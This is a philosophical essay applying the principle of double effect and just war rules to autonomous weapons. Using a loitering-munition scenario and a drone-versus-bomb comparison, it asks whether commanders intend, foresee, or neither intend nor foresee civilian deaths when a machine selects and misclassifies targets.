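# Can a machine-selected strike be intended, foreseen, or neither under double effect reasoning?

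## Double effect and what it means for a machine to select a target

The principle of double effect holds that a serious harm it would be wrong to intend may be permissible as a proportionate, unintended side effect of an act that also does good. Catholic theologians developed the principle, and both they and secular philosophers have applied it to medicine, self-defence and war. It is a familiar explanation of why an air force may bomb a munitions factory knowing that some people living nearby will die, but may not bomb those people to frighten the rest. Much therefore depends on what the person acting intends and what they only foresee. Autonomous weapons complicate this distinction because the person who switches one on does not know exactly whom or what it will strike.

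Suppose a commander's troops are under rocket fire from farmland. She launches two loitering munitions, small aircraft that circle an area until they find a target and then dive into it. She restricts them to a set zone for up to four hours and sets them to find and destroy truck-mounted rocket launchers. One munition destroys a launcher and kills its crew, and a fragment kills a woman walking on the road nearby. The other dives into a flatbed lorry and kills the driver, because the irrigation pipes it was carrying looked enough like rocket tubes for the software to class the lorry as a launcher. The commander never saw any of these people, and the lorry had not yet left its yard when she launched the munitions.

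The driver was a civilian, and the machine attacked him because it had wrongly classed him as a target. The woman was a bystander who died because she was near something the machine attacked. Did the commander intend these deaths, foresee them, or neither?

### The four conditions

Thomas Aquinas usually gets the credit for the principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, he reached it in the thirteenth century while asking whether a man may kill someone who attacks him. Augustine had said no, because he thought private self-defence comes from too much self-love. Aquinas replied that one act may have two effects, only one of which the person intends. The defender intends to save his own life, and the attacker's death lies outside that intention. Aquinas added that a defender who uses more violence than he needs acts unlawfully, even if his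 intention is good.

Later moralists turned this into a test. In the form that Joseph Mangan gave it in 1949, a person may do something that he foresees will have a good effect and a bad one if four conditions hold at the same time:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means that produces the good effect.
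4. There is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

Many writers add a duty to limit the harm. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* includes among its conditions that someone who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so. Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) shaped the modern debate, argued that people who foresee harm to others must accept some extra risk themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce it.

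The standard illustration, as Gould presents it in *Rethinking Intention and Double Effect*, compares two physically identical bombing raids. Strategic Bomber (some writers call him the tactical bomber) attacks a site that matters to the enemy's war effort and foresees that civilians around it will die. Terror Bomber attacks the same site in order to kill those civilians, because he expects the terror to shorten the war. Strategic Bomber's plan meets the conditions on intention and means, since the civilian deaths do nothing to destroy the site, and only the question of proportion remains. Terror Bomber's plan fails both conditions, because the deaths are how he expects to win. The traditional Catholic version of double effect prohibits such a plan absolutely. A secular version can instead require a stronger reason for causing deaths as a means than for causing the same deaths as a side effect.

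Two people can drop the same bombs on the same building with different intentions. Alison Hills, whom Gould quotes, holds that someone intends a result if she aims at it, chooses actions by whether they contribute to it, and monitors her success. If the civilians had left the night before, Terror Bomber would need another target, while Strategic Bomber could fly the same mission and be glad they were gone. Michael Bratman gives the example of a marathon runner who knows that the race will wear down his shoes. The runner plans nothing in order to wear them down, so he has no intention to do it. Bratman still allows that he wears them down intentionally, which leaves room to hold him responsible.

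Some philosophers use the word "intend" more broadly. Jeremy Bentham called a result directly intended if the prospect of it helps move a person to act, and obliquely intended if the person sees it as likely but is not moved by it. Henry Sidgwick counted every consequence that a person foresees as certain or probable as intended, so that people could not escape responsibility by saying they had not wanted it. As Gould notes, law in English-speaking countries generally follows Sidgwick's usage. On that usage Strategic Bomber intends the civilian deaths too, and double effect loses the distinction it depends on. Its defenders need the narrower sense, in which a person intends her ends and her means, and merely foresees whatever else she expects to result.

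Even under the narrower sense, people can disagree about which description of an act is the intended one. Elizabeth Anscombe held that a person intends an act under some descriptions and not others, and that the person's answer when asked why she is doing it shows which. Our commander would answer that she is destroying rocket launchers, not that she is destroying a lorry full of pipes, although one of her munitions destroyed such a lorry. But there must be some limit to how far a person can narrow her intention by choosing her words. Antony Duff remarks that nobody can intend to cut off a living man's head without intending his death. Philosophers call the difficulty of drawing that limit the closeness problem.

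Calling a death "foreseen" does not make it permissible. The act must still meet the fourth condition, and the agent still has a duty to reduce the harm. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine acts indefensibly, even if he intends only to relieve the pain.

### Discrimination and proportionality

Just war theory, the body of thought about when war is justified and how people may fight it, has two rules that follow the same division. They are discrimination and proportionality, which Begby, Reichberg and Syse (2012) list as the usual rules for conduct in war. Discrimination, which lawyers call distinction, requires attackers to direct attacks only at legitimate military targets. Proportionality requires that the incidental harm attackers expect to cause to civilians not be excessive compared with the military advantage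 they anticipate.

Lazar (2017), in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, credits Walzer with the modern defence of discrimination and proportionality. Lazar defines discrimination as the rule that intentionally killing noncombatants is impermissible, and proportionality as the rule that killing them unintentionally is permissible only if the killing is proportionate to the goals of the attack. The attacker's intention therefore determines which rule applies to a civilian's death, and unintended deaths all count towards the proportionality calculation.

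That calculation depends mainly on what the attacker expects. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that contains the main rules on targeting, prohibits an attack that "may be expected to cause" incidental civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so a commander who reasonably expected two civilian deaths may have complied even if the attack caused twenty, while one who expected twenty for a trivial gain may have broken the rule even if, by luck, nobody was killed. Intention matters only in assessing the advantage, because the attacker's aim determines what the attack is meant to gain.

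Discrimination requires more than the right intention. The attack must be aimed at a military target, and the attacker needs grounds for believing that the target is military. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) examines the legal duty behind this second requirement. Under the Protocol, those who plan or decide on an attack must take every feasible step to check that its objects are military objectives and not civilians or civilian objects. States disagree about how sure an attacker must be. The British manual gives the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is substantial, the Norwegian manual requires that the target be more likely than not lawful, and the French and Spanish manuals use a standard of reasonable certainty. The United States requires only a good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation.

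Two of the three parties killed on the farmland fit these rules fairly easily. The launcher crew were legitimate targets. The woman on the road was a civilian near a legitimate target, and proportionality is the rule for people in her position. The driver is harder to place because he was not near the target. He was the target the munition selected, although the commander had aimed only at launchers. The two rules sort victims clearly when the person who decides on an attack also picks what to hit, but in this case the commander did not pick.

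The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on war covers two further considerations that bear on a death like the driver's. The first is how the killing serves the killer. People who attack civilians usually do so opportunistically, using their suffering to pressure a government, whereas soldiers mostly kill other soldiers to remove a threat those soldiers pose. The driver's death fits neither description, because it was of no use to the commander and the driver posed no threat to anyone. The second consideration is evidence. Seth Lazar holds that killing an innocent person is a graver wrong the more reason the killer had to believe that the victim was not liable to be killed. With the lorry, it is unclear whose evidence should count, because the commander had none about this driver and any there was consisted of sensor data inside the munition.

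### What happens when a machine selects

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This is close to the wording of a 2023 United States Department of Defense directive. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), has nearly the same definition. No treaty defines the term. By June 2026, a United Nations expert group had a working text describing a system able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in. But Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the conference that could have opened treaty negotiations in November 2026 agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument, leaving its content and legal status open.

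People usually decide what sort of thing the machine should attack. They give it a target profile, the set of sensor or data features that the machine treats as marking a target. For a type of military vehicle, the ICRC's examples are its shape, its infrared or radar signature, and its speed and direction. People also decide how close a match has to be before the weapon may strike. The commander then chooses the place and time and activates the weapon. Its sensors scan the zone, and its software compares what they pick up with the profile. When something matches closely enough, the machine treats it as a target and strikes, though it may first have to rank the matches if there are several.

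The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition built to destroy air-defence radars, is a simple example of this sequence. It flies to an area its operators have defined and circles there, searching for radar emissions. It compares each signature with a stored library of hostile radars, dives onto one that matches, and breaks off the attack if the radar goes silent before impact. The operators need not know where any radar is, or whether there is one. For Sari, this distinguishes the Harpy from a missile fired at a radar that someone has already found and chosen, because such a missile uses its seeker only to improve its aim.

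Sari's main claim is that selecting a target is a series of stages that each remove some candidates, not a single act of choice. His model is NATO's targeting cycle. The alliance's political council first approves the broad sets of targets that planners may consider. Analysts then look for particular candidates and build a file on each, other staff check how reliable the intelligence is, and reviewers decide whether each candidate is a lawful military objective. The commander approves a ranked list. Just before the attack, the crew must still confirm that what is in front of them is the target on the list. When a target turns up without warning, the military goes through the same steps in much less time.

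An autonomous weapon takes over some of these stages, mostly the later ones. Sari knows of no existing system that automates the whole process, even at a headquarters with plenty of computing power. The best-known candidate for a weapon that automated every stage is the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which a United Nations panel reported in use in Libya in 2020. Sari judges that the panel's account does not show that the weapon carried out the earlier stages on board. At the opposite extreme, a missile flying to fixed coordinates selects nothing. The weapons relevant here fall between these extremes, with the machine finding a particular target within a category that people have chosen.

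This division also applies to the legal duty of verification. Sari breaks the duty into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one to which the information and legal decision apply. With a Harpy, people decide before launch that hostile air-defence radars, as a category, are lawful targets. The machine does part of the information gathering and checking, and it alone confirms the individual target. Its job is fairly easy because the emission it looks for is the feature that defines the category.

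Sari's second example involves the harder task of recognising targets visually. It starts from the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that uses deep learning for image recognition. In ordinary use, a pilot assigns each bomb its target. Sari imagines a similar weapon with more freedom, which searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown, ranks what it finds and divides its attacks among them. Such a weapon matches learned visual features, which are only proxies for the facts that make something a lawful target. Its accuracy depends on how closely those features track the facts. A load of pipes on a flatbed, for example, could match the features without being a lawful target.

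Present practice is mostly more cautious than this. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against targets such as missiles, radars and warships. Most of these weapons are meant for places without civilians, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene. But the ICRC sees a trend towards more kinds of targets and settings, and it wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The problem would be worse if the commander's munitions looked for fighters instead of launchers, because a fighter who is wounded or surrenders becomes protected from attack, possibly a moment before the strike.

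Sari and the ICRC agree that the commander does not choose the particular target, but they disagree about what she can settle in advance. The ICRC holds that only human beings may judge whether an attack is lawful, so when she activates the weapon she must assess every strike it could make throughout its zone and period of operation. That is realistic only under tight limits on targets, place and time. Sari replies that the duty to verify applies to the specific object under attack. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets as a class does not show that a particular object is a launcher rather than a lorry, and at activation there is no particular object to examine. He concludes that part of the duty remains to be carried out after launch, as does the judgement of proportionality, because it requires knowing what the weapon is about to hit and what surrounds it.

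The argument is legal, but it bears on the moral question because it concerns what the commander has in mind at the only moment she acts. On either view, she has in mind a category of target, a zone, a period and perhaps some idea of how reliable the machine is, but no particular individual.

### Weapons that select and software that recommends

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets to people but does not apply force. Project Maven, an American programme, analyses drone video and satellite images to detect and classify objects for human analysts. Israel's Habsora, also known as the Gospel, reportedly cross-checks sources, for instance to confirm that a suspect telephone is at a particular address, and then proposes a possible target. With such software, a person must make at least one decision before a strike occurs, whereas an autonomous weapon needs no human decision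 after activation.

The difference matters for double effect because it changes what the person approves. An officer who accepts a recommendation from Habsora approves an attack on a particular building or man. If the software is wrong, the officer has aimed at a civilian while mistakenly believing him to be a legitimate target, which is an old kind of mistake in war. The commander on the farmland approved a category of target without considering any particular lorry.

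In practice the distinction is not always clear. Sari warns that automation may reduce the human role to confirming what the software proposes, and some states have raised the same worry in the United Nations talks. An officer who approves a long list of names without looking at them has individuals in mind only in a weak sense. Here "commander" means either the person who activates the weapon or the person who approves the machine's selections.

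### Intended, foreseen or neither

The natural answer is that the launcher crew's deaths were intended, provided that a person can intend something about people she has never identified. She might do so through a general intention, which is an intention to act on whatever meets a description without knowing which individuals meet it. She meant to destroy the launchers in the zone, and this was one of them. Someone could still say that she intended only to destroy the vehicle and foresaw that its crew would die, which raises the closeness problem. One could also say that she intended and foresaw strikes of a certain kind but had no attitude toward this particular strike.

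The woman on the road most resembles the people around Strategic Bomber's target. If the commander expected launchers to park near roads and some passers-by to be hit, she foresaw the woman's death, at least as a death of that kind. If the commander had good reason to think the zone was empty, she neither intended nor foresaw the death. It could count as intended only in the broad sense used by Bentham and Sidgwick, and only if the commander thought such a death likely.

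The driver's death could be classed in any of the three ways. One could say that the commander intended it, or at least the strike that caused it, because she set the machine to attack whatever it classed as a launcher and it classed his lorry as one. One could say that she foresaw it, because she knew that the machine sometimes makes mistakes and expected a few, which would put the driver in the same position as the woman on the road. Or one could say that she neither intended nor foresaw it, because she was aiming at launchers, the lorry was not one, and knowing in general that machines err is different from expecting this machine to kill a man delivering pipes that afternoon. If this last view is right, the conditions on intention and means are easily met, and there is no expected death to weigh under the condition on proportion.

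## The case that the commander intends every strike the machine selects

The commander sent the first munition to destroy launchers, and it found one on the farmland and destroyed it. It would be odd to deny that she intended this strike just because she had never seen that launcher, since gunners have long fired at enemies they could not see. According to the view that she intends every strike, her intention left open which launcher would be hit, and the munition selected one, much as a guided missile makes the final corrections to its own course.

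The comparison is imperfect because somebody has already chosen the guided missile's target, as in Sari's contrast with the Harpy. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a paper for the United Nations talks, accepts that a commander who activates a weapon against targets she does not yet know of has no express intention to strike any specific one. Anyone who thinks she intends the strike must therefore explain how an intention with no particular target can cover the target the weapon hits.

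### General and conditional intentions

A manager who emails a party invitation to her whole department intends to invite everyone in it, including a new employee she has never heard of. Her intention is general, because it covers whoever works in the department. The commander's intention to destroy every launcher in the zone likewise covers a launcher parked behind a barn, whether or not the commander knows it is there.

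But the manager can intend to invite everyone in the department without intending to invite any particular newcomer. If one newcomer turns out to be her former husband, she may be horrified to learn that he was on the list. Someone who intends something for a whole class intends it for a particular member only if she believes that member belongs to the class, and the manager had no beliefs about the newcomer. So the commander had no intention about the launcher behind the barn when she activated the weapon. More plausibly, destroying it carried out an intention she did have.

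Her intention is also conditional, meaning that she intends something to happen if a certain event occurs. A householder who sets a spring gun, a shotgun rigged to fire when someone opens his shed door, intends to shoot whoever opens it, even if he is asleep when it goes off. Someone who posts a letter bomb intends to kill a particular person whenever that person opens the envelope. An officer who orders sentries to fire on anyone who crosses a line intends that anyone who crosses be shot, even if he hopes nobody will. The commander might also be glad to find no launchers in the zone, but this would not show that she didn't intend to destroy any that were there.

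The sentries have to recognise that someone has crossed the line and then choose to fire. The spring gun and the letter bomb are closer to the munition because they need no further human choice to attack. They can also hit the wrong person. The householder wants to shoot burglars, but the gun fires at anyone who opens the door, including a neighbour's child, and a secretary may open the letter bomb. In each case the trigger is only a rough proxy for the person the owner wants to hit, as is a target profile.

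In English-speaking countries, the criminal law doctrine of transferred malice allows a court to convict the sender of murdering the secretary because he set out to murder someone. The doctrine does little to settle the lorry driver's case, because the commander set out to destroy launchers, which she was entitled to do. She had no guilty intention that a court could transfer to the driver.

### Bratman's three tests

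Bratman observes in *Two Faces of Intention* that people settle on plans in advance and use them to coordinate what they do later. Intentions are typically parts of these plans, and the plans are partial. Someone who decides in January to visit Rome in June has not yet picked a flight, and planning would be of little use if she had to settle every detail first. The commander's plan is partial in the same way, since it leaves open which launchers the munitions will hit and where.

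In his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman distinguishes Terror Bomber from Strategic Bomber by three features of intending an end: working out how to achieve it, ruling out plans that conflict with it, and adjusting one's conduct until it is achieved. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the civilians. He would reject an otherwise useful troop movement if he thought it would lead the enemy to evacuate them, and if they moved, he would try to follow them with his bombs. Strategic Bomber does none of this, although he is just as sure the civilians will die.

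The commander's general intention easily passes the first test. Once she had decided to destroy the launchers, she had to work out how, and she chose loitering munitions, a profile, a zone and a four-hour period. She did not reason this way about the particular launcher behind the barn.

The second test gives a similar result. Once she has decided to destroy the launchers in the zone, she cannot also plan to jam the munitions' sensors there or send her own truck-mounted launchers through it that afternoon, because those plans conflict with her general intention. But she would not have seen any of her plans as conflicting with the destruction of that one launcher, since she did not know it existed.

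The third test is harder to apply because she may be unable to do anything once the munitions are in the air. If they found nothing, she would presumably send more, and if she learned that the launchers had moved to the next farm, she would move the zone. Her intention still guides her to that extent. But the munition does the moment-to-moment tracking, and whether that counts as her conduct depends on whether the munition is merely her instrument.

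Bratman holds that the marathon runner wears down his shoes intentionally without intending to, and he supports this distinction with another example. Someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target with a missile in each. The games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets, and he knows this. He hits one. He surely hits it intentionally, since he was trying to and it took skill. But if he intended to hit that target, he must equally have intended to hit the other, and a rational person does not intend two things he knows he cannot both do. Speaks (2004), in *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View*, describes the distinction as one between acts a person intends and acts the person does in the course of fulfilling an intention.

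This supports the claim that the commander intentionally destroyed the launcher behind the barn, because she can destroy it intentionally in carrying out her plan without ever having had it in mind. The parallel is imperfect because the player could see both targets and was trying to hit each of them, while the commander was trying to hit this launcher only if the munition's search was part of her own attempt.

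### Who acts when the weapon strikes

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), the philosopher Nathan Wood argues that the commander intends the strike. He points out that the law defines attacks as acts of violence, and that an act needs an agent. Autonomous weapons are not agents, so they cannot attack. They only "execute processes" on behalf of the people who deploy them. In Wood's view, a munition after launch is essentially like an artillery shell in flight. Wind may push a shell somewhere the gunner could not have predicted, but the shell does not decide where to land. Machine-learning software makes the range of possible outcomes harder to predict, but it does not make the weapon an agent.

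Wood (2026) develops the point in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* by comparing such weapons to a thermostat. Someone who sets an office thermostat to 72 degrees controls the temperature, even though the device does all the adjusting. In Wood's military example, a combatant wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in "grid square D-14" and deploys a weapon able to do it. Every armoured vehicle the weapon targets is then targeted as a result of the combatant's will and in accordance with it. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending".

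This holds only if the user understands the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and she should also limit where and for how long it operates. Wood excludes weapons that keep learning after launch. The user can narrow the outcomes further, for example by requiring radar, sound and ground vibration all to indicate a tank before the weapon fires, or by sending it out at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving heavy machinery. Such restrictions make the weapon carry out her will more precisely.

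Wood is more worried about decision-support systems, and shares Sari's concern about officers who merely confirm what the software proposes. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) adds that such an operator may control every strike while exercising little judgement about any. If Wood is right, strikes that result from one activation a commander has planned carefully may reflect her own will more than forty strikes approved in an afternoon reflect the approving officer's.

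Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, reaches a similar conclusion about criminal law. A crime normally has a material element, which includes the act, and a mental element. Some theorists hold that any movement of a machine can count as an act, willed or not, so the machine could satisfy the material element. Gaeta sets this aside and holds that the person who uses the weapon performs the act of attacking, even when an algorithm identifies and selects the target. If the weapon malfunctions and hits civilians, its user has still carried out the attack, just as she would have with a faulty conventional missile.

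This does not show that the user intended to hit them. Gaeta separates the act of directing an attack from the circumstance that makes it criminal, such as the target being civilian, and asks about the user's state of mind for each. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal seems to have required intent only for the act, and something less for the civilian status of the victims. The International Criminal Court's rules require intent for both, so although the commander certainly intended to launch an attack, that would not be enough to convict her there of intentionally attacking a civilian.

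The same gap weakens Wood's argument if someone uses it to show that the commander intends every strike. Suppose a ski patrol sets off an avalanche to make a slope safe, and the snow buries a hiker nobody knew was there. Only the patrol acted, because snow is not an agent, but the patrol did not intend to bury anyone. Similarly, because a weapon cannot act, a human must have carried out the strike, but we cannot infer from this what that human intended. We cannot infer it from the human's control over the weapon either, since Strategic Bomber controls his bombs and still does not intend the civilian deaths.

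We can hold a commander responsible for a wrongful death without saying that she intended it. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, regards autonomous weapons as sophisticated tools and holds the people who use them responsible, roughly as with existing smart weapons. One of his examples is Steven Green, an American soldier who joined in the rape and murder of an Iraqi girl and killed her family. Green had earlier told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill. Schieman argues that Green's superiors share the blame because they left him on duty despite clear evidence that he was unfit for it. None of them intended the murders. A commander who deploys an unfit weapon could be to blame on the same grounds.

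The United States has relied on a similar idea in the United Nations talks. Its 2018 paper described the key issue as ensuring that machines help to "effectuate the intention of commanders" and the operators of weapons. It wanted to do this through testing, training and clear displays, and it rejected "human control" as the standard because a person can exercise control without judgement, or judgement without control. In a 2024 submission, the United States still gave priority to whether people can rely on these weapons to select and engage targets.

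The *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) states that a commander can respect the rule of discrimination by intending to make potential military objectives the object of attack, provided that the weapon is reliable enough to direct force against them. This is effectively a general intention, though the document does not use that term. It does not attribute to her an intention to make each particular strike.

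### Activation or engagement

It is much easier to argue that the commander intends the strikes if the act to be judged is her activation of the munitions. She then acts only once, and the relevant intention is the general one she had at that moment. If each engagement is a separate act, each needs its own intention, and nobody had one about the launcher behind the barn.

In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 called for meaningful human control over "individual attacks". Wood replies that requiring direct control over each strike would prohibit missile defences that have to work faster than people can, and would cast doubt on older weapons that split into several warheads in flight, since their operators cannot know exactly what each warhead will meet. Wood adds that an "attack" in law can be a concerted effort made up of many strikes.

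The United States agreed in its 2019 paper that a single firing might be only part of an attack, but it also held that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack. This is a problem for the view that the commander's intention lies in the activation, because the attack may start later, while she is doing something unrelated. Gaeta's analysis is more helpful here because it attributes the attack to the user whether or not she is doing anything when the munition dives.

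Philosophers disagree in a similar way about ordinary actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on action, one can treat what a person does and its results as one action with many descriptions, or as separate actions in which one generates another. On the first approach, the commander's pressing a key, launching a munition and destroying a launcher are all the same action. But Donald Davidson, who defended this approach, held only that an action must be intentional under some description. The commander's action was intentional as an attack on launchers in the zone. Counting her actions differently does not settle whether it was also intentional as the destruction of that launcher, or of a lorry.

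It matters more whether the commander can still intervene. Suppose the munition sends back a picture before it dives and she can call it off. If she sees a particular vehicle and lets the strike go ahead, she has an attitude towards that vehicle, much like an officer who approves a recommended target. If she has no link to the munition, activating it is her last decision, and any intention behind the strike has to come from that decision.

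Even then, her intention may include conditions she never states. In the 2018 paper, the United States gives the example of a ceasefire agreed after a commander authorises an attack but before the weapon strikes. A hit on the authorised target could then be an "unintended engagement". The commander meant to destroy launchers while the fighting lasted, so a munition that correctly identifies a launcher an hour after the ceasefire does not carry out her intention. American policy at the time therefore required weapons to finish within the period the commander had in mind, or to stop or request further instructions.

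### Hitting the right target for the wrong reason

Now suppose the developers trained the software on photographs in which launchers always stood under pine trees, and it learned to recognise the pattern of shade. On the farmland, a launcher happens to be parked under a pine. The munition detects the shade, classes the object as a launcher and destroys it. Did the commander destroy the launcher intentionally, even though the munition responded only to the shade?

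Philosophers call this the problem of deviant causal chains. *On deviant causal chains* discusses Davidson's best-known example, a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip slackens and the man falls. His desire and belief caused him to let go, and they are the sort that would explain his doing so deliberately, but he did not do it intentionally. Davidson concluded that an action is intentional only if the mental states cause it in the right way, and he doubted that anyone could say exactly what the right way is.

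In the climber's case, the causal chain goes wrong between his thoughts and his hand. The commander activates the munition deliberately, so the trouble in her case comes later, as it does in another example Davidson discusses. A man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the intended victim to death. The gunman wanted the death and caused it, but we would hesitate to say that he killed the man intentionally.

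One could answer that the result must come about roughly as the person planned. The gunman's plan did not involve pigs, but the commander's plan may have been no more detailed than "the software will find the launchers", and the software did find one. She probably did not know which features it used. By this standard the hit was intentional, but the standard seems too generous, because the vaguer her understanding of the weapon, the more lucky accidents would count as part of her plan.

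A better question is whether the munition was responding to the launcher. It would not have struck the launcher in the open, and it would have dived on a hay cart in the same shade. The hit was therefore a coincidence, like the death under the pigs. A weapon need not detect the very feature that makes something a lawful target, but the feature it does detect should reliably go with launchers in the place where the commander uses it, and not only in the training photographs. If the enemy in this area regularly hides its launchers under pines and nobody else parks there, shade is a crude but useful guide, and the hit looks much less accidental.

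Whether even a correct hit was intentional can therefore depend on facts about the software that the commander does not know. Her action in the lucky strike was not necessarily wrong, since the launcher was a lawful target anyway. But the American condition about reliability and Wood's demand that users understand their weapons now have a purpose besides protecting civilians, because reliability is part of what makes a successful strike something the commander did intentionally rather than a result she merely hoped for.

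### When the machine is wrong

A defender of the view might still argue that the commander intended the strike on the lorry. People intend their means as well as their ends, and the commander's means of destroying launchers was to have the munitions strike whatever their software classed as a launcher.

This argument is partly right. The munition did what the commander had arranged for it to do, and the strike was intentional under the description "hitting an object that the software has picked", but not under the description "hitting a civilian lorry". Even an officer who approves a strike on a particular man, wrongly believing him to be a fighter, does not intend to kill a civilian, and double effect does not class that officer with Terror Bomber. The commander is even further from intending the driver's death.

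Bratman's tests also count against including the lorry in what the commander intended. She did not have to work out how to hit lorries. She could have closed the road to civilian traffic without frustrating any of her plans, and if the driver had turned back, she would have had no reason to send the munition after him. She wanted the munitions to strike what the software picked only because she expected it to pick launchers.

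The writers and officials whose arguments best support this view do not claim that commanders intend every strike. Wood describes the user of a weapon that is poor at distinguishing tanks from bulldozers as intending to destroy tanks while knowing that civilians could die. The user remains in control of the weapon, but Wood does not claim that the user intended to hit the bulldozer. In its 2018 paper, the United States classed accidental attacks that kill civilians as unintended engagements, a category that would make no sense if commanders intended everything their weapons hit.

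So the view is persuasive for the launcher, as long as the munition found it by a reasonably reliable route and nothing like a ceasefire had intervened. It fails for the lorry, at least given what this commander wanted. Suppose, though, that another commander says she is hunting launchers but actually wants to stop all traffic in the zone, and she lowers the required match until the munitions will dive on almost any large vehicle. Her general intention is then to destroy vehicles, whatever she writes in her orders, and the lorry falls within it.

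We could find evidence of this in how she set the profile and what she treated as success. If she counted the lorry as a good result, or chose the next zone because it had more lorries, she was aiming at lorries. If she learned of the mistake and sent up more munitions with the same settings, the evidence would be less clear. She might still be aiming only at launchers, but she could no longer say she did not expect to hit a lorry.

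## The case that wrongly selected civilians are foreseen side effects

In the farmland case, the commander may have foreseen the lorry driver's death as a side effect, like the death of the woman on the road. If so, the test for both deaths is proportionality, and it makes no moral difference that a machine singled the driver out. Wood defends this kind of view by comparing two ways of attacking the same building.

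### A bomb and a drone

An enemy command centre in a city is staffed mostly by soldiers, but five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, usually work there. Next door is an office building with a few dozen workers. The command centre matters so much to the enemy that, Wood supposes for illustration, up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate to the gain from destroying it.

The commander has a precision-guided bomb and a small four-rotor drone with a gun. The bomb would destroy the building and kill everyone in it, with a slight risk to the people next door. The drone recognises combat dress with high reliability and weapons in people's hands with medium reliability. Wood expects it to kill all the soldiers and to target three to five civilians by mistake. The commander knows before she launches the drone that it sometimes mistakes a mop or broom for a rifle, or a telephone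 receiver for a pistol.

If ten civilians are at work, the drone is expected to kill no more than five of them, while the bomb would kill all ten. Both attacks are proportionate because they stay under the limit of twenty. But the commander also has a legal duty to choose the feasible method that will harm civilians least. Wood concludes that using the bomb would be unlawful unless there were a military reason to save the drone, such as using it on a later mission.

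One can object that the civilians die in morally different ways. The bomb kills a cleaner because he is inside a building that the commander wants to destroy. The drone kills him because its software has classed him as an enemy and aimed a gun at him, so he is himself the target, like the lorry driver. The rule that protects him is therefore discrimination, and killing many soldiers in the same raid does not make up for attacking him. The drone strike would then be more proportionate than the bombing but still break a rule that the bombing does not. Its three deaths could be worse than the bomb's ten, as they would be if a soldier walked in and deliberately shot three secretaries.

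Wood replies by asking who breaks the rule, when, and with what combination of act and intent. If the breach happens at launch, the commander is sending a weapon against a military objective, and she can direct it there more precisely than she could the bomb. The drone may not reliably distinguish civilians from soldiers, but the bomb cannot distinguish them at all. If the breach happens when the drone fires at the cleaner, the commander's intent is the same as it would have been with the bomb, since in both cases she is attacking a command centre and knows that civilians inside will probably die. Wood also holds that weapons do not act, so the drone itself cannot break the rule.

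The comparison with the bomb is weaker than it looks. A bomb cannot tell people apart, but nobody relies on it to do so. The commander has identified the building, and she does not need to assess each person inside because she is not attacking them individually. The drone leaves the building standing and disables the command centre by shooting the people who work there, so the building can hardly be the only target.

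Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to each specific target, which also counts against treating the building as the only target. He cites the appeal in Dragomir Milošević's war crimes case, in which the defence argued that attacks were lawful because of the character of the zones where they took place. The judges rejected this argument and asked about the status of the people targeted in each incident. By the same reasoning, working in a military building does not make a cleaner a military target.

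The lower death toll does not settle the matter either. Wood points out that everyone the drone kills would have died under the bomb, so the civilians have a good reason to prefer the drone. None would be worse off, and some may survive. But the soldier who shot three secretaries could say the same if the alternative was to bomb them, and his act would still be wrong under double effect. The argument also depends on the commander having a bomb she could permissibly use. If she had only the drone, she would have to defend the three to five deaths without the comparison.

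Wood also does not say whether the commander could switch off the drone's search for weapons. The drone finds the soldiers by their combat dress, and it kills the cleaners because it also looks for weapons and mistakes their mops for them. Without the weapons search, it would still find every soldier but would not kill the cleaners. If the commander can switch off the search but leaves it on, perhaps to catch armed people who are out of uniform, she has to justify the cleaners' deaths by the value of catching those people, not by the value of killing the soldiers in uniform, whom the drone would have killed anyway.

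These criticisms don't refute Wood's claim about intent, which is the part of his argument that matters most for double effect. The soldier who shoots three secretaries intends to kill them, whereas the commander who launches the drone may not intend to kill any civilians, even though she is attacking people and not just a building.

### Intending to hit this person and intending to hit a civilian

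In one of Anscombe's examples, a man knows that he is sawing a plank but may not know that it is Smith's. If he doesn't, he saws the plank intentionally, but his act is not intentional under the description "sawing Smith's plank". Similarly, a sentry who mistakes a civilian cleaner's mop for a rifle and shoots him intends to shoot this person but does not intend to shoot a civilian.

Someone can also intend to hit a civilian without intending to hit a particular person. Terror Bomber intends to kill civilians but may have no particular civilians in mind. A sniper who shoots a woman he knows to be a secretary intends both to hit that person and to hit a civilian. The commander who launches the drone seems to have neither intention, because she has never heard of the cleaner and is not trying to kill civilians.

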